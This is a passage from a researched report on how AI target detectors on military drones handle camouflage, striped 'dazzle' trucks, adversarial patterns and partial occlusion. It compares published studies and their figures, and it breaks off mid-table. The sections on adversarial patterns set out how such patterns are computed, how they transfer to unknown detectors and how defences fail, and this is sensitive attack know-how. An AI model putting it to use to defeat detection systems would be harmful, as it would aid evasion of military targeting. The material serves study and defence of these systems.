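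On netting, the bars gained 8.1 points, more than half of the 14.4 gained by Qwen's edits. On foliage, the bars gained only 4.5 points compared with 20.1 for the edits, so most of the benefit there probably came from learning what branches and leaves look like on a vehicle.

On multi-spectral covers, by contrast, training with the unadapted Qwen's edits lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9, and training with Flux's edits lowered it to 66.5. The researchers think the editing models had seen few such covers and drew them badly. A detector trained on these pictures learned an appearance that real covers don't have, along with foliage and netting that didn't help on this test.

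The researchers adapted Qwen to add multi-spectral covers to pictures of vehicles. They took 14 real photographs of covered vehicles and used Qwen to remove the covers, which gave them pairs of pictures, with and without a cover, to train it on. They did the same with 37 pairs for foliage and 24 for netting. The adapted edits brought the multi-spectral score to 76.5. Increasing their share to half of the mixture raised that score to 79.8 but lowered the foliage score from 68.9 to 62.9. Training for one cover can therefore hurt performance on another, and an average score may hide the drop.

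The direction of this effect is plausible, but three runs on 69 photographs can't establish its size. The multi-spectral scores varied between runs, with standard deviations of 2.6 points without added pictures and 4.6 with Qwen's edits, so chance may account for some of the 4.5-point drop. Black bars also lowered the score when they made up a quarter of the mixture, but raised it to 77.3 when they made up half.

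Training on too many edited pictures caused a different problem. A detector trained only on Flux's edits scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on uncamouflaged ones. Stein and colleagues think it had learned a new shortcut, looking for traces of the editing, which real photographs lack. Removing the roughly 10 percent of pictures with visible faults, such as a missing or enlarged gun barrel, made no meaningful difference, so the harmful traces were probably ones that people don't notice.

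All these results come from one detector, and another design's scores might fall or recover more. The test sets are small and uneven, with fewer than 20 photographs on average for each combination of vehicle and cover. The researchers compared the mixtures on the test photographs, so the best score of 69.9 is probably a little too high. But they decided when to stop training by checking uncamouflaged pictures, which may have lowered the scores on camouflaged ones. The study also can't show how well detection works from a drone several hundred metres away. Vehicles look smaller from that distance, and low contrast, which hardly mattered in close-ups, could lower scores much more.

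### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with bold white markings began to appear on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described two patterns on KamAZ and Ural trucks, broadly straight stripes and leaf-like swirls. Both extended over the wheels and tyres. Russian bloggers said the paint was meant to defend against drones that recognise targets automatically, particularly the Hornet, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana.

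The stripes resemble the "dazzle" camouflage that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Submarine crews had to estimate a ship's course and speed before firing a torpedo, and the shapes on its hull made this harder. The trucks' paint is supposed to prevent recognition, so dazzle's record at sea is a poor guide to whether the paint works.

Some experts expect dazzle paint to affect vision-based targeting. The makers of the Hornet trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, according to Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian article that draws on The Telegraph. Humphreys told RFE/RL that dazzle paint makes the trucks out-of-distribution, meaning they no longer resemble the images the classifier learned from. De Cubber said the patterns would "certainly" affect a detector if they were missing from its training data.

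Others doubt it. Russian military bloggers were scornful, and one quoted in iDNES.cz's *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy“. Věří, že kamufláž je ochrání před drony* wrote that the stripes could help only if the trucks drove in a herd of zebras. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, which Lrytas quotes, expected little more than a small psychological effect on a drone operator, who might not even notice the stripes on a thermal camera. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, similarly told France 24 that paint does not change how a vehicle looks in infrared. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, was more cautious, because the paint might reduce the heat a truck gives off.

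Much of this disagreement is about whether a person or software is looking at the truck. Newdick suggests that the paint is for the search phase, when software scans a road before anyone has chosen a target. An operator who relies on the software to flag trucks may never look at a striped one that it misses, even though he would have recognised it at once. If he is watching the road himself, the stripes make the truck easier to find. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. This check does not catch targets that the software missed.

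These are all expert opinions, and none of the commentators cites a test of a detector on striped trucks or a count of striped and plain trucks hit. Lrytas reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi identified 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, but the stripes appeared only at the end of that month. The closest measured case is the multi-spectral cover in Stein and colleagues' test, which also changed the surface and left most of the shape unchanged. It suggests that stripes would moderately reduce detection in clear close-ups. But bold stripes change a truck's appearance more than a dull fabric cover does, and a truck on a road is smaller in the image, so the effect could be quite different.

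### Tyres on aircraft wings

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite images showed bombers parked with rows of old tyres on their wings and fuselages. A bomber looks like a large, smooth cross from above. The tyres cover part of its surface and add dozens of dark shapes, although a person can still easily recognise the aircraft.

The usual evidence that this works is a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. She told a panel in September 2024 that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*). TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented her remark as confirmation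 from the American military.

Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" while explaining why models need frequent updates, but she didn't name a model, test or failed attack. In DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*, her colleague Michael Foster, CENTCOM's chief data officer, spoke of the "presumed point" of the tyres. Her remark is decent evidence that people with access to military models regard the problem as real, but it doesn't establish what the Russians intended or whether the tyres ever saved an aircraft.

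TWZ had suggested that the tyres were meant to counter missiles that match the camera image against a stored picture of the target, which is not how a trained detector works. Tyres could disrupt both methods, but a failure of one would not be evidence about the other.

### "Less than half of the targets"

The only battlefield figure comes from Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones. "Automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets," he said in March 2026, according to Air Force Times. He said this was because the targets are all camouflaged. He thought automatic targeting was effective in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open.

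Matviyuk's figure is an estimate given in an interview, though he knows how his drones perform and, as a manufacturer, has little commercial reason to understate it. He did not say how many attempts it covered, which sensors the drones carried or what counted as capturing a target. Without a success rate for uncamouflaged vehicles under similar conditions, nobody can tell how much of the failure was due to camouflage rather than distance, smoke or the small cameras on cheap drones. The article supports his remark with Pentagon figures for Maven, which correctly identified about 60 percent of objects overall and fewer than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, but neither figure isolates the effect of camouflage.

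His figure, a rough share of targets, also can't be compared with the 56.8 from Stein and colleagues, which is an mAP score for telling apart seven types of vehicle in close-up photographs.

### Repainting and retraining

A camouflage pattern protects a vehicle only until the other side trains its model to recognise it. Humphreys told RFE/RL that engineers would have to retrain a classifier on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and the cycle would start again. Moore described the same problem on the American side, saying that if a command waits six months for a model that can handle tyres on aircraft wings, the enemy can put something else on them the next day.

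The benefit of retraining depends heavily on its speed. Suppose crews adopt a new pattern every T days, and engineers need R days from its first appearance to put a retrained model on the drones. If retraining fully solves the problem, the model is out of date for a share R/T of the time, or all of the time if R is longer than T. With a new pattern each month, a model that takes six months to retrain is always out of date, while one that takes a week is out of date for 7 days in 30, or 23 percent of the time.

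In 2024, Foster and Moore wanted analysts to be able to build a working model in seven days or less, using software that let them label new pictures and retrain a model without an engineer. CENTCOM planned to give models from five companies to its own users and to forbid the companies from helping them. Even a week may be too slow in Ukraine. Gregory Allen, who chaired the CSIS panel, cited his colleague Kate Bondar's view that models there need to change every week because Russian tactics do. With T and R both at seven days, the model is always trained on the previous pattern.

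Stein and colleagues' results suggest that retraining may need fewer real pictures than Humphreys' estimate implies. The team trained the detector on 1,080 edited images and no real photographs of camouflage, and 14 real examples were enough to teach the editing model an unfamiliar cover. In principle, someone who finds a few photographs of a new paint scheme on social media could produce training images the same day. The improvement was only partial, though, and the study did not test getting new software onto thousands of drones.

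Crews must paint every truck, while one new model can serve every drone that accepts an update. A bold pattern is also a liability once the other side has learned it. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks, so engineers could train a drone to look for the stripes. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) reports a similar problem in experiments with computed patterns in aerial images. Larger and more opaque patches confused a vehicle detector more but were themselves easier to detect.

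Training a system to look for stripes could also cause false detections. Marijan warned that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. To avoid retraining for each new pattern, engineers might instead train a model on so many random patterns that it stops using paint to identify vehicles, much as Geirhos and colleagues did when they repainted ImageNet in random styles. Such a model might cope with new stripes, but it would also lose one of the few visible differences between an army KamAZ and a civilian one.

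It is hard to say which side is ahead. In an Economist article that Infobae published in Spanish, a spokesman for Brave1 acknowledged that the Russians were adapting but said Ukraine was adapting faster. Brave1 promotes Ukrainian military technology, and the spokesman gave no figures.

### Nets that give the vehicle away

Some specialists claim nearly the opposite, that AI will find camouflaged vehicles that people overlook. Alexander Schwegmann, a camouflage researcher at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute of Optronics, System Technologies and Image Exploitation, argues that AI is giving the advantage back to the side doing the searching. In Saab's *Why camouflage designers can’t ignore AI*, he gives the example of camouflage nets. Factories print them from a template, so the pattern repeats at regular intervals. A neural network can learn this repetition, even though a person may not notice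 it among leaves.

Saab sells camouflage, so it has an interest in persuading armies that their present nets are out of date. Schwegmann does not work for the company and his argument is reasonable, but the article cites no experiment in which people and a detector searched the same images. Stein and colleagues' detector improved from 60.4 to 74.8 on netting after training with Qwen's edits, which shows that a model can learn to cope with nets. But the vehicles in those photographs were in plain view, so the result does not show that the model would find a vehicle that a person had missed.

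The two claims are compatible if they concern different models and different tasks. A detector trained without examples of nets may mislabel a tank under one, while a detector trained on thousands of nets may spot the net immediately. But detecting the net doesn't identify the object underneath, which could be a T-90, a Leopard 2 or a decoy. Schwegmann says the main benefit of AI is how quickly it turns large amounts of sensor data into usable information. He says it still has difficulty with heavily concealed or low-contrast objects, and with viewing conditions too different from those in its training data.

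## Patterns designed against the detector

An adversarial pattern is one that a computer calculates to make a model err. Anyone with a copy of a detector can measure how each change to a pattern affects the detector's score and keep the changes that lower it. People usually design nets and paint schemes by eye, or by guessing what will confuse a machine. Nobody has shown that the stripes on Russian trucks were calculated this way.

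### How the search works

Training a detector adjusts the numbers in its network. The search for an adversarial pattern keeps those numbers fixed and adjusts the pattern's colours, a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the detector's score.

A pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next, so the program pastes it into many images and varies the simulated distance, angle and lighting. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, give a general objective for the search. In slightly simplified form, it is

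p* = arg min over p of { E[S(f(A(x, p, t)))] + λR(p) }

Here p is the pattern, x is an image, and t is a random choice of distance, angle and lighting. A pastes the pattern into the image under those conditions, f is the detector, and S is the score f gives the real target. E is the average over many images and conditions. R is a penalty for patterns that would not survive printing, such as pixel-sized specks, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. p* is the pattern with the lowest total.

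A lower average detection score doesn't always mean more misses. Suppose a vehicle scores 0.9 in each of five views. One pattern lowers the score to 0.1 in one view and has no effect in the others, for an average of 0.74. Another lowers it to 0.5 in all five. A search that minimizes the average score would select the second pattern. If the detection threshold is 0.6, that pattern hides the vehicle in every view. If the threshold is 0.4, it never hides the vehicle, but the first pattern still hides it in one view.

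Any pattern also covers part of the vehicle, which can cause errors by itself. To separate the two effects, Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted random patterns onto car roofs in aerial images. Their detector scored 56.2 mAP on the original images, 20.0 with random patterns and 6.0 with computed ones, so covering the roof accounted for most of the drop in mAP. The pattern's design had a larger effect on the detector's confidence that an object was present, which fell by 29 percent with random patterns and 73 percent with computed ones.

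### From altered pixels to painted cars

The earliest attacks, from 2013 and 2014, changed image files by amounts too small for people to see. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes a classic method with the formula x′ = x + ε × sign(∇g(x)). The gradient ∇g(x) gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error, and the method moves every pixel in that direction by the same small amount, ε. Together, these changes can alter the model's output.

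Altering an image's pixels directly requires access to the image inside the other side's computer. An intruder with that access could do more damage in other ways, so military interest centres on physical patterns that a camera can photograph. In 2017, researchers showed that a printed patch could fool a classifier. A year later, others made a 3D-printed turtle that a model labelled as a rifle.

A flat patch works only from some angles and distances (Li, Tan and colleagues, *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, 2024), so researchers began computing textures for the whole surface of a vehicle. For *ACTIVE* (2023), a team photographed two model cars, one of them patterned, in five places, from all sides and at 5 to 12.5 metres. The pattern lowered the scores of all four detectors tested.

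### Tests on full-size cars

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, covered a full-size Audi with a computed pattern. They tested it on models from self-driving research that combine views from six cameras into a map of the surroundings. They took 150 sets of images of the car in normal paint, 150 with their pattern and 150 with an older computed pattern.

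The new pattern eliminated 49.6 percent of the detections made by BEVFormer-base, the model used to compute it. It eliminated 47.0, 64.4 and 42.1 percent of the detections made by three other models, which weren't used to compute it. The older pattern, computed against single-camera detectors, eliminated between 29 and 43 percent. The researchers didn't photograph the car with a random pattern, so unfamiliar paint alone may have caused some of these losses.

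Woo and Lee tested their printed patterns on real cars, filming from a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. They used YOLOv3, the 2018 detector for which they had computed the patterns. At 40 metres, patterns on the roof cut its average confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of the usual level, including when the cars were moving. At 60 metres, the figure ranged from 21 to 75 percent, depending on the car and the light. Over that range, the score of a car that normally gets 0.9 would fall to between 0.19 and 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss the car at 0.19 but still detect it at 0.67.

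In simulation, patterns around the car lowered the detector's confidence more than patterns on its roof, but on the street the roof patterns lowered it more. Evaluators who test only digitally may therefore misjudge which pattern is the greater threat.

Many other physical tests cover much shorter distances. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a printed patch on a person worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patterns with a phone and found that the patterns weakened with distance and in brighter light. The detector's average precision for people rose from 60 to 85 as the distance increased to 9 metres.

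### Attacking an unknown model

An enemy will rarely have a copy of the detector on a drone, so it usually computes a pattern against a substitute model and hopes that the pattern transfers, meaning that it also works on the real detector. In 2022 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, in which Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much inside knowledge of a model helps an attacker. They attacked a small classifier that sorted tiny pictures into ten classes and was normally right 73 percent of the time.

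| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the network's numbers | 8% |
| Training images and network design | 10% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| Training images only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Keeping the model secret helped surprisingly little in this experiment, but the attacker could alter every pixel and trained the substitute model on pictures very similar to the secret model's. Military footage is harder to imitate. Blurring the substitute's training pictures to make them less similar raised the secret model's accuracy under attack to only 20 percent, but blurring is a milder change than using footage from a different war.

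Patterns computed against one detector can also weaken others, including larger models. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study from Germany's Fraunhofer institute, computed clothing patterns against one version of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, and tested them on simulated people. Compared with random patterns in the same colours, they lowered average precision by 18 points on the most resistant version of YOLO and 51 points on the least resistant. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), vehicle patterns lowered average precision by at least 47.1 percent on detectors that had not been used to compute them. The YOLO versions had all been trained on the same public photographs, however, so they probably rely on similar cues. A military detector trained on secret footage may rely on different ones,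 and the patterns may then be less effective against it.

Switching to a newer kind of model doesn't guarantee protection. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) computed a separate patch against each of six detectors and five small vision-language models, which find objects described in words. They pasted the patches digitally onto pictures of people and counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size. The patches defeated the detectors in 18 to 78 percent of these pictures and the vision-language models in 9 to 58 percent. Results varied more within each group than between the two groups.

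The models also failed in different ways, some by drawing no box and others by drawing one in the wrong place. For InternVL3-2B, a vision-language model, almost all failures on familiar kinds of pictures were missing boxes. On street scenes from another collection, the patch caused failures less often, but most of them were misplaced boxes. Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes more dangerous than missing ones because software that uses the output can't easily tell them from correct answers. In a guidance unit, a misplaced box could become the aim point.

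### RAND's doubts and the replies

Zhang and colleagues concluded that patterns designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. Their main evidence was a test in which they filmed a Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with and without printed patterns, and ran the footage through three detectors. In digital tests, the patterns had cut detection almost to zero. On the real footage, they disrupted the detectors' bounding boxes at low altitude, in one case making a detector report the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), the camera could no longer resolve the patterns, and they stopped working.

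The researchers reasoned that a pattern meant to defeat distant surveillance aircraft would have to be at least as big as a football field, which is too big for a moving vehicle. An attacker also can't choose the angle or distance from which the other side films. Conventional concealment is often cheaper and more effective, and once defenders discover a pattern, they can retrain the model to handle it. But discovery may take a while, because no alarm is raised when a pattern makes the model miss an object.

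They also calculated that, at 30 frames per second, a pattern that worked in 99 percent of frames would still let the detector find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. Software could use those sightings to follow the vehicle. This is the weakest of their arguments, because it treats errors in different frames as independent, when a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

Later experiments weaken the claim about moving vehicles. Lyu and colleagues covered an ordinary car, and Woo and Lee's patterns still had an effect at 40 and 60 metres. The 30-metre limit applied to one camera and one set of patterns, so these results don't really contradict it. A pattern's effect depends on how many pixels it covers. With the same field of view, a camera with four times as many pixels across the frame would show the same detail at 120 metres as RAND's camera did at 30. But software often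 shrinks the frame before the detector processes it, which removes the extra detail.

RAND was also considering surveillance from far away, whereas an attack drone flies right up to its target. A pattern too small to resolve at 500 metres may be clear at 30. But a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 30 metres in about a second, so the pattern has very little time to work. By then the drone has also been tracking the vehicle from frame to frame, and none of these studies tested whether a pattern can make a drone lose a target it is already tracking.

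DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is more cautious than RAND. It accepts that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, but concludes that the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. Its SABER programme is assembling a team to attack military AI with physical objects, cyber operations and electronic warfare. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported that the programme would last about two years.

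### Patterns that people notice

Many computed patterns are a jumble of bright colours, which is a drawback if soldiers are also looking for the target. A pattern that looks natural can be less effective against detectors. Across the detectors in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, average precision for people was 34 to 44 with three conventional kinds of patch, but 71 and 73 with two kinds that resembled ordinary pictures.

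The Fraunhofer study suggests this trade-off may be less severe when the pattern covers all of a person's clothes. Its patterns used fixed sets of camouflage colours and looked much like the angular designs some armies already wear. Random patterns in these colours left the detector's average precision at 59 to 70, while patterns computed to defeat the detector lowered it to 26 to 29. Changing to another set of colours largely removed the effect, so fading, dirt or inaccurate printing might do the same. The study was a simulation and did not test whether people would overlook the patterns.

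### Training on attacked images

One defence is to show the model attacked images during training. Yan and Yin express the idea as

min over θ of E[max over x′ of L(f_θ(x′), y)]

where θ stands for the numbers in the network, x′ is an altered version of a training image, y is the correct label and L is the error. The inner step looks for the alteration that causes the largest error. The outer step adjusts the network to reduce that error. Because the program has to search for a new attack throughout training, the method takes much more computing than ordinary training.

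Lyu and colleagues used a simpler version, retraining their models on 500 simulated images of the patterned car. The table shows average precision in simulation, on a scale from 0 to 100, for five versions of BEVFormer. The versions marked "with map" also label the area around the car.

| Model | Normal paint | Computed pattern | Same pattern after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 61.8 | 19.1 | 61.5 |
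| Small | 72.1 | 28.5 | 47.9 |
| Tiny | 51.4 | 38.1 | 41.6 |
| Base with map | 75.0 | 32.9 | 68.3 |
| Small with map | 63.4 | 33.1 | 59.9 |

After retraining, the base model recovered almost all of its lost performance, while the small one recovered less than half. These scores are for the pattern used in retraining, so they don't show how the models would perform on a new one. Part of the gain may come from extra training on simulated images. Another model in the study, which marks the area covered by vehicles, did better on the patterned car after retraining than it had on the normal car before retraining.

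Broader training can help a detector find people wearing adversarial patterns. *PBCAT* (2025) describes a detector trained against many computed alterations. In four videos of people in adversarial clothing, it found them in most frames, whereas a conventionally trained detector often missed them. The training slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary images.

### Finding the pattern first

Other defences look for the patch and blank it out before detection. Zheng and colleagues compared nine of these methods on pictures of people. Without a defence, the patches reduced average precision to 30.7, averaged over 11 detectors. The best method, NutNet, raised it to 76.5 and took 71 milliseconds per image. Another, PAD, reached 76.1 but took about 30 seconds per image, long enough for a drone at 100 kilometres an hour to fly more than 800 metres. On real photographs, PAD also tended to mistake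 people for patches and erase them.

These defences work best on the kinds of patch they were trained on. With one called SAC, the detector's average precision was only 4 on an unfamiliar type of patch. Training SAC on a larger and more varied collection, which still didn't include that type, raised the precision to 71. A second defence improved only from 18 to 22 on the same patches. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can also often compute a pattern that gets past it.

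Another option is to look for the pattern itself as a sign that something is there. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten trained a detector to find ten published patches in satellite images and got an F1 score of 0.999, which means almost no misses or false alarms. The test used the same ten patches as the training, so the score shows how easy known patterns are to spot, and new ones could be much harder.

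### Using several sensors

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining cameras with other sensors, since a printed pattern that fools a camera shouldn't affect radar. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it. Researchers have also made clothing that fools thermal detectors.

The benefit of adding a second sensor depends on how the system combines the two sensors' reports. Suppose a pattern makes the camera miss half of all vehicles, while radar misses 20 percent, and the errors are independent. If a report from either sensor is enough, the system finds 90 percent of the vehicles. If both must agree, it finds only 40 percent, fewer than radar would find alone. But if each sensor raises a false alarm at 5 percent of empty places, accepting either report raises that rate to almost 10 percent, while requiring agreement cuts it to 0.25 percent. A weapon that requires agreement to limit false alarms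 is therefore easier to hide from, because the pattern has to defeat only one of its sensors.

Real errors may not be independent either. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, despite carrying cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software kept reclassifying the woman, and each time it discarded the record of her movements. The accident involved no adversarial pattern, but it shows that extra sensors help little if the software combines their data badly. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the attacking team would have to consider several sensors. It planned to test vehicles including a ground robot with cameras and lidar and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras.

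## Targets that are partly hidden

A wall, a hedge or a fold in the ground can hide much of a vehicle without any effort by its crew. Engineers call it occlusion when something in the scene or on the lens, such as a tree trunk or dried sea spray, blocks the sensor's view of part of a target. Unlike a net or a coat of paint, a wall leaves the visible half of a tank looking as it did in the training images, but models still make many more mistakes than when the whole tank is in view.

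### Missing parts and added edges

Cover can hide the parts that distinguish one vehicle from another. Basu, Dey and colleagues, in *Integrating shape- and CNN-based features for zero-shot and low-shot learning*, trained networks on web photographs of five American military vehicles and used US Army software to simulate vehicles in defilade (behind protective ground). One network recognised the Bradley, a tracked infantry vehicle, well until 75 percent of it was hidden, the level at which its turret disappeared. At that level the network also mistook some MRAPs (mine-resistant trucks) for Humvees, because both are boxy and little else remained visible. The share hidden is therefore a crude measure of difficulty, since a half-hidden tank is much easier to recognise when its turret is showing.

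The covering object also adds its own edges. A network receives a full grid of pixels, with nothing to mark which ones show the covering object instead of the vehicle. Its first layers respond to the edge of a wall the same way they respond to the edge of a hull.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out small squares in ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 classified a flatworm with random squares blacked out as a crossword puzzle. When half of each photograph was black, many of its answers fell into a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its answers changed quickly even when the researchers started with the squares that mattered least to the original answer, so the main cause must have been the black squares themselves rather than the lost information.

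### Convolutional networks and transformers

A CNN is prone to this error because it slides small filters across the image to combine neighbouring pixels, then combines the results over larger and larger areas in later layers. A filter that straddles the edge of a wall mixes pixels from the wall with pixels from the tank, and later layers spread the mixture further. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and every layer uses a step called attention to calculate how much weight to give each patch when updating the others. In principle, a transformer can give almost no weight to patches that show only wall.

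Early results suggested a very large difference between CNNs and transformers. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out random patches covering half of each ImageNet photograph. ResNet-50, a CNN, then classified 0.1 percent of the images correctly, while DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, classified 70 percent correctly. The researchers also compared the numbers each network computes just before it answers, with and without the missing patches. The correlation was 0.13 for ResNet-50 and 0.77 for a larger DeiT, so hiding the patches changed these numbers much more in the CNN than in the transformer.

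Much of that gap came from comparing an old CNN with a new transformer. In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with ConvNeXt, a modernised CNN, and Swin, a transformer of matching size and accuracy. ConvNeXt kept a large part of its accuracy with half the patches removed, and Swin was only slightly better until the loss became severe. The researchers also simulated a kitchen where one object passed in front of another. Both networks failed in much the same way during the pass, although Swin did better when the covering object was directly in front.

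### Eighteen military vehicles

The most relevant study of military vehicles comes from the Dutch research organisation TNO. For *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues collected about 50 public photographs of each of 18 vehicle types, including the T-72, T-90 and Leopard 2 tanks, the BTR-80 troop carrier and an ordinary military truck. They used 20 photographs of each type for training and checking, and tested on the rest.

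They tested nine pretrained models of the CLIP family, which classify a picture by comparing it with written class names. This is called zero-shot classification because the models get no labelled examples of the vehicles. Three models, including one CNN, came from the original CLIP release. Three came from CLIPA, which uses less compute for training, and three from PE-Core, which has better training data and alters the training pictures in more varied ways.

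The researchers drew five kinds of grey cover over the photographs:

- Snow consisted of scattered dots one to three pixels across.
- Rain consisted of near-vertical streaks.
- Slide was a single block that advanced from the left edge, as if the vehicle were behind a building.
- Bars were six evenly spaced vertical strips that grew wider.
- Grid blanked out randomly chosen cells of a regular grid.

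Each cover hid from 0 to 100 percent of the image, in steps of 5 percent. These percentages refer to the whole image, so a 20 percent cover may hide only the ground beside the vehicle.

That gives 21 accuracies for each model and cover, A₀ to A₂₀. To reduce them to one number, the researchers used the normalised area under the accuracy curve (NAUC). With 21 levels there are 20 intervals, so

NAUC = (1/A₀) × (1/20) × [(A₀ + A₁)/2 + (A₁ + A₂)/2 + … + (A₁₉ + A₂₀)/2].

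The formula printed in the paper has one term too many. The sum divided by 20 is the model's average accuracy over the whole range of cover. Dividing that average by A₀, the accuracy without cover, gives the NAUC. A model that starts at 80 percent and falls in a straight line to zero averages 40 percent, so its NAUC is 50 percent.

In the table, B, L, H and G mark increasing sizes within a family, and all figures are percentages.

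| Model | Accuracy without cover | NAUC, snow | NAUC, rain | NAUC, slide | NAUC, bars | NAUC, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50x4 (CNN) | 34.8 | 38.2 | 32.6 | 72.2 | 50.0 | 48.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (32-pixel patches) | 31.0 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 75.0 | 60.6 | 57.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (16-pixel patches) | 34.8 | 60.0 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 54.5 | 64.5 |
| CLIPA L | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 76.0 | 71.9 | 69.0 |
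| CLIPA H | 65.2 | 60.4 | 61.7 | 76.5 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| CLIPA G | 68.5 | 64.6 | 65.0 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 75.2 |
| PE-Core B | 70.5 | 47.4 | 44.1 | 68.9 | 60.1 | 59.3 |
| PE-Core L | 81.0 | 60.4 | 62.2 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 76.7 |
| PE-Core G | 88.5 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 78.6 | 83.7 | 80.1 |

Scattered cover hurt every model more than one large block did. With about 80 percent of the picture hidden, PE-Core L lost 21.6 points of accuracy when the cover was bars and 60.2 points when it was rain.

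Patch size helps to explain this, because a transformer can ignore a spoiled patch only if it has clean ones to use instead. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels divides into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A block over the left quarter leaves 140 patches untouched. If snow hides just 1 percent of the pixels at random, each patch of 256 pixels has only a 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.08, probability of staying clean, which leaves about 15 clean patches in the whole picture.

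The researchers also made attention maps for CLIP ViT-B/16, which highlight the parts of a picture that contributed most to an answer. When nothing covered the vehicle, the highlighted areas lay on it. In 20 percent rain they began to drift into the background, and in 70 percent rain most of them were off the vehicle. When a block slid across the vehicle, the highlighted areas stayed on the part still in view. These maps show only a few example pictures, but they fit the scores.

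The CNN and CLIP ViT-B/16 were equally accurate without cover and almost equally accurate with the sliding block, but CLIP ViT-B/16 scored about 22 points higher in both snow and rain. Larger models also kept more of their accuracy. Van Woerden and colleagues credit better training for PE-Core L's lead over the similarly sized CLIPA L. They may well be right, but PE-Core L also received larger pictures, 336 pixels across instead of 224, and the finer detail could help by itself. Each test ran once on roughly 30 pictures per type, so differences of two or three points mean little.

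### What "less robust" means

NAUC measures how much of its accuracy without cover a model keeps as cover increases, so an inaccurate model can still score well. A model that named the same vehicle every time would be right about 5.6 percent of the time at every level of cover, and its NAUC would be 100 percent. In the table, CLIP ViT-B/16 and PE-Core L have nearly the same snow score, 60.0 and 60.4, but their average accuracy in snow is 21 percent and 49 percent, respectively. These averages are each model's score multiplied by its accuracy without cover.

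The problem matters most for the study's finding on extra training. Van Woerden and colleagues adapted CLIPA L to the 18 vehicles both by training only a new final layer and by retraining the whole network. Training only the final layer raised accuracy without cover from 55.6 percent to 88.0 percent according to the abstract, or to 84.0 percent according to the paper's table and text. The snow score fell from 54.0 to 36.0, and the researchers concluded that this kind of training reduces robustness to scattered cover.

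But 54.0 percent of 55.6 is 30.0, and 36.0 percent of 88.0 is 31.7, so the two models were correct at about the same rate over the full range of snow. Using the lower figure of 84.0 instead of 88.0 brings the rates even closer, as this table shows.

| Version of CLIPA L | Accuracy without cover | NAUC, snow | Average accuracy, snow | NAUC, slide | Average accuracy, slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
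| No extra training | 55.6 | 54.0 | 30.0 | 76.0 | 42.3 |
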